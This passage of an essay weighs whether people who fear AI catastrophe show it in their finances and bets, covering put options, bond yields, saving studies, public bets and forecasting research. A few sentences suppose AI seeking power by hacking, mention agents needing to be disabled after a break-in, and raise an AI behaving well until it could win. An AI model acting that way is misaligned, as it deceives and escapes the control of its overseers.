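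The blog Strange Loop Canon starts from Cowen's position and asks why anyone who expects a catastrophe would not keep renewing long-dated puts, unless they expected it to be almost instantaneous. It argues that to refuse, a person must believe both that she is right and that she can't convince others in time. But it also notes that an investor can run out of money while waiting for the market to agree with her. It ends by changing its position on people who can't say what will happen or when, concluding that there is very little they can bet on and that their belief is unfalsifiable. Unfalsifiability is a weakness of the sudden-catastrophe defence, but it doesn't show that the people who hold the belief are insincere.

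Cowen also replies to the practical objections, several of which had been collected by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems. Someone who doesn't know when the crisis will come can buy new puts each year, he says, and someone who doesn't know which shares to short can't think the risk is very systemic. He adds that if the world ends suddenly, a person who paid for puts out of her savings has not lowered her standard of living. This is true, but if she survives and there is no crash, she loses all the money she spent on them. At a real return of 5%, premiums of $5,000 a year for ten years would otherwise have grown to about $63,000.

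He then argues that very smart people make so many obvious errors on this subject that one has to wonder about their motives. Perhaps, he says, they dismiss a mundane prospect such as $100 billion in extra cyber costs because they are attached to a more dramatic fear, which also bonds their social group. He had suggested in his earlier post that, deep down, they know it won't be that bad.

Being attached to a dramatic fear is a different accusation from knowing better deep down, because a person attached to the fear believes in it, while a person who knows better does not fully believe it. Neither accusation follows from a refusal to buy put options unless the person also expects a market crash that would make the options pay off. Cowen says that few if any of the worriers are buying them, but he gives no count, and people don't usually make their holdings public. A fairer test would be to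 ask each person first how likely they think a market crash is, and only then what they own.

### Holding AI shares

Many people worried about AI risk have instead invested in the expectation that prices will rise. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. He followed the advice to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips, and made money. Others recommended taking a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares, or buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. These are the reverse of put options and pay off if the market rises sharply.

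Yglesias says the safety case has two steps, that AI will transform the world and that this carries a nontrivial chance of extinction. The second step drives the policy recommendations, but the first matters more to an investor. For an investor, he says, the opposite of the safety advocates' position is "it's all a bubble". He also finds it "a little embarrassing" for the advocates that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism about AI.

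Strange Loop Canon objects that a person who buys Nvidia is betting that AI will become powerful, not that it will be deadly. Her profits support her forecast of the technology, which matters because many sceptics doubted it, but they don't show whether she believes AI will cause extinction.

Theory suggests that the deadly part needn't affect a portfolio at all. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a model from the blog Model Thinking, whose post has the title "The end times portfolio is long". An investor divides her money between a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky share in something else. The risk of extinction makes her value the future less, but it changes neither the average return on the shares nor their riskiness, so it doesn't change the best mix. In the textbook case with only one kind of share, the rule is:

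fraction of wealth in shares = (expected share return − bond return) / (risk aversion × variance of share return)

If shares return 5 percentage points more than bonds with a standard deviation of 16%, and the investor's risk aversion is 4, she should hold about 49% of her wealth in shares. Her p(doom) does not change this figure as long as extinction is unrelated to how shares perform beforehand. Clara, who expects a crash first, should hold fewer shares or buy puts, while someone who expects a boom first should hold more shares.

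The same standard should apply to sceptics. People who say that AI is mostly hype are making a prediction about share prices. By Cowen's rule they should short AI companies, but if they hold an ordinary index fund, they own shares in them. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes one such short position, a private bet of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. Sceptics who haven't done anything similar may dislike shorting or doubt that they can time the fall, and these reasons excuse them as much as they excuse people who worry about AI risk.

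### Interest rates

The value of puts and shares depends on how a catastrophe unfolds. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates should respond to the prospect of extinction itself, however suddenly it comes, because that prospect affects how people divide their spending between the present and the future.

Someone who gives up a dollar of spending today can lend it and spend 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. She discounts next year at a rate ρ because she is impatient, and by a further δ because she may be dead. An extra dollar also means less to her the richer she is. Economists usually assume that its value is proportional to c^−σ, where c is her consumption and σ measures how much she dislikes uneven spending. She has no reason to lend more or less when a dollar is worth the same to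 her either way:

c₀^−σ = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × c₁^−σ

Taking logarithms, and writing g for the growth of consumption, gives approximately:

r = ρ + δ + σg

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish fold δ into ρ and write r = ρ + σg. People have little reason to save if AI is going to make everyone rich or kill everyone, so in either case borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the period, would add only about 2.2 percentage points.

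Actual long-term rates were low. The real rate on 30-year US government debt averaged 0.7% over 2022, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed the markets were wrong could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

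In theory, fear of extinction pushes real interest rates up. But some people's p(doom) also includes disasters that destroy wealth and leave survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation. Fear of these disasters gives people a reason to save as a precaution, which economists think lowers real rates. This could offset the effect of fear of extinction.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for the effect in the bond market. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If releases make investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should rise around those dates. Instead, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

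To check whether the decline in yields was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured the yield changes around them. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The decline was concentrated in the 17 releases for which the date moved earlier. In a window of 15 trading days either side of those releases, random dates would produce a movement that large less than 1% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A stricter test, which shifts the whole yield series in time, gave 3% for that window and 12% for a window of 30 days either side. The 12% result is not significant by the usual standards.

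Taken at face value, a simple model implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world so rich that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the fall in that probability would total nearly 3 points, which is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

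Economists have proposed several ways that good news about AI could lower bond yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds may become poorer and more anxious to save. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest instead that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the model releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases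 of models that anyone can download.

Both versions of the Andrews and Farboodi paper found falling yields, but the interpretation has changed. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the first version with the single word "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because yields move around model releases even on bonds that have no direct connection with AI. The theory predicts a rise, and people can read a fall as evidence for or against belief in transformative AI, so yields are a poor guide to what investors think about extinction. They are a worse guide to any one person's sincerity, since Clara may simply disagree with the market.

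### Saving under the threat of death

Individual saving bears more directly on the question. During the Cold War, many people thought a nuclear war might kill them, and the economist Joel Slemrod asked whether they saved less as a result. His *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added measures of the perceived threat, including the setting of the Doomsday Clock, to a standard equation for American saving. In his tests, a greater perceived threat was associated with a large fall in private saving, though he had written in an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), that he did not consider the tests conclusive.

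Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen rich countries over 1981–84 and found that net private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of the population who thought a world war likely. The effect looks too large to be the response of individuals. If it held across the whole range, a country where everyone thought war likely would save 41 points less than one where nobody did, which is more than most countries save. With only nineteen countries, some other national difference could easily be responsible.

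Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* avoided this problem by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who said they feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after the analysis controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Of the nuclear studies, this one is the most relevant to AI because it compares a person's stated fear with the same person's finances, though it can't show that the fear caused people to save less.

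Studies of individual illness come closer to showing causation. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy reached some places before others. As life expectancy rose, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. A third study looked at people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

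People who expect to die early change their plans, at least when the news is personal and comes from a doctor or a researcher. If someone worried about AI risk behaves exactly like her neighbours, that needs explaining, and the higher her p(doom), the more explanation it needs.

### Planning for survival

People who expect an AI catastrophe but still save for retirement often argue that they should plan for the futures in which they survive, because savings make no difference in the others. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of survival will still want a pension if humanity survives. This is a good reason not to empty her pension fund, but it doesn't justify saving as much as she would if she expected no catastrophe, because she benefits from money she spends now whether or not she survives, and from savings only if she does.

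A small calculation shows how far her saving should fall. Suppose she earns all her income in one period and lives on savings in the next, which she will reach with probability s. To keep the example simple, she is not impatient and savings earn no interest. If σ is again her dislike of uneven spending, her best plan satisfies c₁ = s^(1/σ) × c₀. The fraction of her income she should save is then:

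s^(1/σ) / (1 + s^(1/σ))

Now suppose instead that she earns the same income in both periods and can borrow without interest. The same condition gives the amount she should borrow, as a fraction of one period's income:

(1 − s^(1/σ)) / (1 + s^(1/σ))

| p(doom) before the second period | Saves, σ = 1 | Saves, σ = 4 | Borrows, σ = 1 | Borrows, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
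| 10% | 47% | 49% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 46% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 36% | 82% | 28% |

A 10% risk changes saving by less than the ordinary differences between households. A 90% risk has a large effect on someone who doesn't mind uneven spending over time, but a cautious person still saves more than a third of her income, because she reasonably fears being poor in the one future out of ten in which she lives to be old.

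Caplan's remark that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively seems weaker given the last two columns. Someone with a 10% p(doom) should borrow little even at zero interest, and, as with prepaid bets, a slightly higher rate would remove her reason to borrow at all. His point is stronger against someone at 90%, who should take on substantial debt even according to the cautious column.

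Even heavy borrowing wouldn't show whether a person expects AI to kill him or make him rich. By the argument of Chow and colleagues, someone who expects AI to make everyone very rich should also spend now and repay the debt later, when he has more money. Some people who expect transformative AI may instead have a reason to save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over workers' jobs and each household's share of the proceeds depends on its wealth at the time. Households then compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, so someone who takes AI very seriously might save more than her neighbours.

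Someone who honestly puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% is almost as likely to have an ordinary pension, a mortgage and an index fund as someone who honestly puts it at 0.1%, or someone who states either figure without meaning it. Such finances are informative only when a person claims that extinction is both very likely and near. Even then, an observer would learn more from how her finances changed as her p(doom) rose than from comparing them with a stranger's, because her caution and habits would stay roughly the same. If her estimate went from 5% to 80% within a few years and her saving, giving and work did not change at all, it would be fair to doubt that she had taken in the second number.

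## Bets on outcomes that can be settled before a catastrophe

Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, and people's savings and debts depend on too much besides their p(doom) to be a good test of it. People who disagree about AI risk can avoid both problems if they find an earlier event for which their views imply different probabilities, and bet on that.

Suppose Alice thinks AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 and Bob thinks it won't. An event is 40% likely to happen by 2030 if Alice is right, and 20% likely if Bob is. Bob sells Alice a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. She values the ticket at $40 and he values it at $20, so each expects to gain $10.

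Carol, an observer, gives Alice's view a 10% chance of being right. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 40/20 = 2, so Carol's odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75 and her odds fall to 1:12, or 7.7%. To move from 10% to 64%, she would have to see four independent events of this kind all happen.

Now suppose the event is 40% likely on both views. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether or not the event happens, so Carol stays at 10%, and there is no price at which Alice and Bob would both expect to profit from a bet. This can be true even of a startling event. If Bob, like Alice, expects AI to become brilliant but thinks it will be harmless, the arrival of brilliant AI doesn't help Carol judge which of them is right.

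### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for an event they disagreed about. They chose whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano separately put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at 4%.

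Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano proposed that a gold should earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, so that someone who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice the weight. This matches the ratio of the probabilities they had given a gold, 16% to 8%. Without a gold, Christiano would get only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight (92/84), because both men had expected that result. When a commenter objected that a doubling was far too much, Christiano agreed that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

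They also left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had written that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. Christiano gave his criteria on the page for the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems within the 4.5 hours allowed each day. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

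Shortly before the International Math Olympiad, Manifold's traders put the chance of an AI winning gold at 45%. In July, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, reported gold-level performance in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The market jumped to 93%. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the announcement met the formal standards yet, but thought it was close to a win for Yudkowsky. By Christiano's own criteria, it looks like Yudkowsky won.

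The bet was about capability. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but that forecast doesn't address whether such AI will be safe. Both men worry about AI, so the result can't show that the sceptics are wrong, except those who thought machines would not manage such mathematics.

Christiano did find that a motive had slightly biased his forecast, which he could check only because he had written down a number. He first thought 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate to 8% within a week, after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He later wrote that the final number was still too low because he tended to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in his own field and had "a desire for consistency". He didn't think this was the main reason for his error, since progress in mathematics had been near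 the 90th percentile of what he expected.

The two men had more trouble finding events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. Christiano reported no clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days". He offered a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won only once the end of the world seemed too near for four such years to happen first, and Christiano admitted that a payout right before the end was unsatisfying. As with put options, someone who expects a sudden catastrophe has very little to bet on.

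### Exams and economic growth

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm from autumn 2022. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "a mass hysteria". Matthew Barnett, who then studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, bet him $500 at even odds that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. They agreed that Caplan would grade the exams and another economist would hear appeals, and Barnett paid his $500 at once.

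Three months later a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, a newer model. It scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that the model had seen his blog post in training, then accepted friends' assurances that it hadn't. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That autumn GPT-4 took a new midterm. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan gave it 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. By early 2025 Manifold's traders gave him a 7% chance of winning.

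Barnett had made a mistake in the same direction. He and a partner had bet that AI would advance more slowly than some people expected. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* says their prospects were poor because his timelines "were simply too long" and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

Caplan's exams test only capability, so he can consistently lose this bet and still bet against extinction, as he did with Colbourn in 2026. How much the loss should change a sceptic's mind depends on why he was sceptical. If he was calm about AI because he thought it was overrated, good exam results remove part of his reason, and his p(doom) should rise. If he always expected capable AI and thought people would control it, his p(doom) can stay the same. Likewise, someone who worries because progress is fast should worry less if it stalls. Asking people for their reasons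 before the result is known makes it harder for them to switch to new ones afterwards.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to bet on something closer to the danger. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling by 2044 would take average growth of about 7.2% a year. Caplan is the judge and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes.

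The "famine" half of this bet concerns danger, but the contract pays the same for either half. One person might see a 5% chance of the boom and a 20% chance of the collapse, while another sees a 25% chance of the boom and no chance of the collapse. Karnofsky's side is worth taking for anyone who puts the combined chance above 1 in 6, so both should take it, though only the first is worried about a collapse. The contract also doesn't require AI to cause the collapse, so one caused by a nuclear war would count. If Caplan or Karnofsky dies before the bet is settled, a backup judge still names the winner, but nobody pays.

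*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest of these bets, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win $240,000 if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and lose $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho if it doesn't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so an ordinary recovery from a slump can't win the bet. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone before any boom would, like Moll and Ho, bet against this growth.

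| | Christiano–Yudkowsky | Caplan–Barnett | Caplan–Karnofsky | MacAskill's side–Moll's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | A on five of six exams | World output quadruples or halves | US output per person grows 15% in a year |
| Deadline | July or end of 2025 | 30 January 2029 | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| Stakes | Credibility | $500 each | $1,000 against $5,000 | $60,000 against $240,000 |
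| Break-even probability | None (stated: 8% and 16%) | About 50% | 17% | 20% |
| Bears on | Capability | Capability | Capability and disaster, mixed | Capability |

### The forecasts of 2022

Bettors choose their own questions, and luck can decide a few bets. In a tournament, many people forecast the answers to the same long list of questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) for a contest on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

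The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the 2025 accuracy report. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

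Both groups underestimated AI. Four questions concerned results that AI systems had reached by July 2025, three of them on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading:

| Result reached | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
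| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results aren't independent, because one general surprise about the speed of AI could explain them all. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one surprise does explain them all, the evidence is worth little more than a single ratio of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

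The experts' advantage on AI also looks less like special insight when compared with their climate forecasts, which were too optimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and green technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI.

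The Institute divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates if sound judgement led to low estimates and motivated reasoning to high ones, and higher estimates if fear of AI came from superior insight. The results are only weak evidence against these explanations, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy on such questions is little evidence of an ability to foresee something new.

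Underestimating AI doesn't prove a motive, since an honest method can produce the same error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, which is usually the winning strategy, may do worse on AI than reasoning from a big idea such as the steady gains from larger models. Some experts see no special problem and count the misses of 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error. But according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The innocent explanations become less plausible each time a forecaster learns of the error and repeats it.

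More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result would favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but otherwise would favour the superforecasters only very slightly.

### Ranking questions by how much they would matter

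Most of these questions had little to do with extinction. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Each person then named events that would change that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely, in some cases only if an earlier event had happened. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened and if it didn't.

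The value of information of a question is how far its answer should move a person's estimate on average, counting both possible answers and how likely each is. Carol's example gives a simple version. She is at 10%, and her chance that the event happens is 22% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20%). A yes would raise her by 8.2 points and a no would lower her by 2.3, so the average movement is:

0.22 × 8.2 + 0.78 × 2.3 = 3.6 points

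An event that would move her from 10% to 50%, but that she thinks is only 1% likely, scores 0.8 points. An event that is equally likely under both views scores zero. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move her by 18 points on average, so the first question scores 20% of the maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues also scored questions as a percentage of the maximum, and the real scores were much lower than Carol's. The best question, at 6.34%, was whether by 2050 AI will have caused large-scale deaths and the response will have been ineffectual. The second best, at 3.55%, was whether by 2030 AI systems will have shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. McCaslin and colleagues compared these interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular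 forecasting platforms. The best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025).

Sceptical forecasters change their estimates little even when good questions resolve. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and doesn't raise it much after a single bad year may just be following her own stated probabilities.

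The experts and the superforecasters also preferred different questions. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts cared more about whether anyone had succeeded in making advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. There were only eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical, and the experts were all highly concerned, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the groups' views on risk or from their training.

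How such a question resolves can depend on its exact wording. One that scored 1.59% asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it seeks power by means such as hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hacking, but a bettor would still have to show how much it cost to disable the agents.

For a test of motivated reasoning, the most useful product of the method may be the written record of how far each forecaster said in advance that each answer should move them. From 2030, McCaslin and colleagues hope to compare these statements with how the forecasters actually update. Someone who updates as promised only when the answer is welcome will be easy to spot.

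### Forecasts of smaller disasters

Smaller AI disasters might be the best thing to bet on, since concrete harm scored so well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of such an event by 2031 at 25%.

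The event would do little to separate experts from superforecasters. If it happens, their likelihood ratio is 62/70, or 0.89, which slightly favours the superforecasters. People who disagree about extinction can agree that software will at some point wreck a power grid. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI with aims of its own. A smaller disaster could even make extinction less likely if it led to protective rules, as some respondents expected warning events to do.

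The same survey provides some link between the capability bets and danger. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two scenarios equally likely would start at 6%, and evidence of rapid progress would move her towards 10%. A sceptic who expects powerful AI to be safe will reject the 10% figure, and can do so consistently however well AI performs on an exam or an olympiad.

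The AI-generated forecasts that Harford cites come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose contributors include Philip Tetlock. The forecasts also cover smaller disasters, starting at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford sees this as an advantage because we can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

How much we can learn about catastrophes from small losses depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills at least a thousand people. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster three times rarer, the yearly chance of losing at least 800 million people is about 0.015%. If it makes a disaster only twice as rare, the chance is about 0.17%, eleven times higher. Even after decades of small accidents, we might not know which factor is right.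 An AI that behaved well until it could win would also not show up in the record of small accidents.

AI systems that make forecasts have no careers or old predictions to defend, which should be an advantage on this subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional questions, which conditional trees depend on. When told to adopt the view that powerful AI is coming soon, they raise every estimate related to AI without working out what follows from that view, much as people do when their numbers come from their general attitude to AI.

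### Markets that settle without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to reward forecasts of events that nobody will ever be able to check. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows privately and states a probability. After every forecast the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs:

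payment = r × ln(new / previous) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − previous))

Suppose the previous forecast of extinction was 10%, a forecaster raises it to 20%, and each unit of payment is worth $1,000. If the market closes at 25%, she earns about $85. If it closes at 5%, she loses about $77. A forecaster who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

The last forecaster's prediction is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, share the same prior and know this about one another. It also assumes that their private information is independent once the true answer is fixed.

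The payment formula rewards a forecaster for stating her best guess of the final number. That guess equals her own probability if forecasters share a prior, but people who argue about AI extinction have very different priors, despite having mostly read the same arguments. Someone who puts extinction at 80% and expects a group of sceptics to finish at 2% therefore expects to earn the most by saying 2%. Shared bias causes the same problem. If every later forecaster is biased towards alarm, the final number will be too, and anyone who corrects for the bias will earn less.

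Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that related methods have had few practical trials, with mixed results. The scheme might work among people who share a starting point and differ only in what they have seen. But people who are concerned about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it could each run such a market, arrive at very different figures, and pay their own members for agreeing.

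## What a willingness to bet does and does not show

People who call for bets on a catastrophe usually assume that someone's willingness to put money on a prediction shows whether they believe it. An economist writing on Econlib (2013) described challenging environmental doomsayers to buy oil futures if they feared that oil would run out within a few years. Because so few people buy them, the economist suspected that many doomsday prophets "don't even believe themselves deep down". Cowen reasoned similarly about people who fear AI but own no put options.

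That argument is about whether people hold the beliefs they state. Much of the suspicion in the AI dispute is that people do hold their beliefs, but only because the beliefs suit them. Experiments using money to study both problems suggest that a financial stake can help distinguish what people believe from what they merely say, but does little to distinguish motivated beliefs from those based on evidence.

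### Harold Camping's followers

The Econlib economist had also written about Harold Camping, a Christian radio host who predicted that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, so economists could test whether his followers believed him.

The experiment's logic is useful here because a prophecy with a deadline two weeks away avoids most of the problems with bets on extinction. The prophecy itself differs from fear of AI. Camping took an exact date from Bible verses and claimed certainty, while arguments about AI concern machines that people can study, and few people who worry about AI claim to know the day.

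In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted end. They recruited followers outside a Bible study that Camping led in Alameda, California, and, for comparison, members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a day of judgement but hold that nobody can know the date. After four exclusions, the sample was 23 followers and 29 Adventists.

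Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The smallest circled sum was their cutoff. The experimenters tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count and, if it did, drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the sum on that ball received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead. Anyone else received a $5 cheque immediately.

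Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. It gives people no reason to misstate their cutoff, because the cutoff affects only whether they take the sum on the ball, not how large the sum is. Suppose the lowest sum a woman would accept is $20. If she claims to need $50 and the ball is marked $30, she gets $5 now instead of the $30 she would have preferred. If she claims to need only $10 and the ball is marked $15, she has to wait for $15 when she would rather have had the $5.

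The median cutoff was $7 among the Adventists and $500 among the followers. Of the 23 followers, 22 would accept nothing less than $500, and the other had a cutoff of $200.

To turn a cutoff into a belief, let v be the cutoff and p the probability that the world carries on. Let δ be what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone sure of being alive to spend it. A person who doesn't mind risk is indifferent when:

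5 = δ × p × v

If the median Adventist expected the world to carry on, δ was 5/7, or about 0.71. With a cutoff of $500, the equation then gives p = 1.4%, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. This figure is a minimum because the choices stopped at $500 and because risk aversion would make the true belief stronger. A follower who privately gave the prophecy an even chance should have accepted $14.

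The result depends on followers being about as patient as Adventists, but not on the exact Adventist cutoff. Using the mean cutoff, about $20, instead of the median still gives a belief of 96%. The Adventists' modest cutoffs also suggest that people understood the task and trusted the researchers to pay, although Camping's followers might have trusted academics less.

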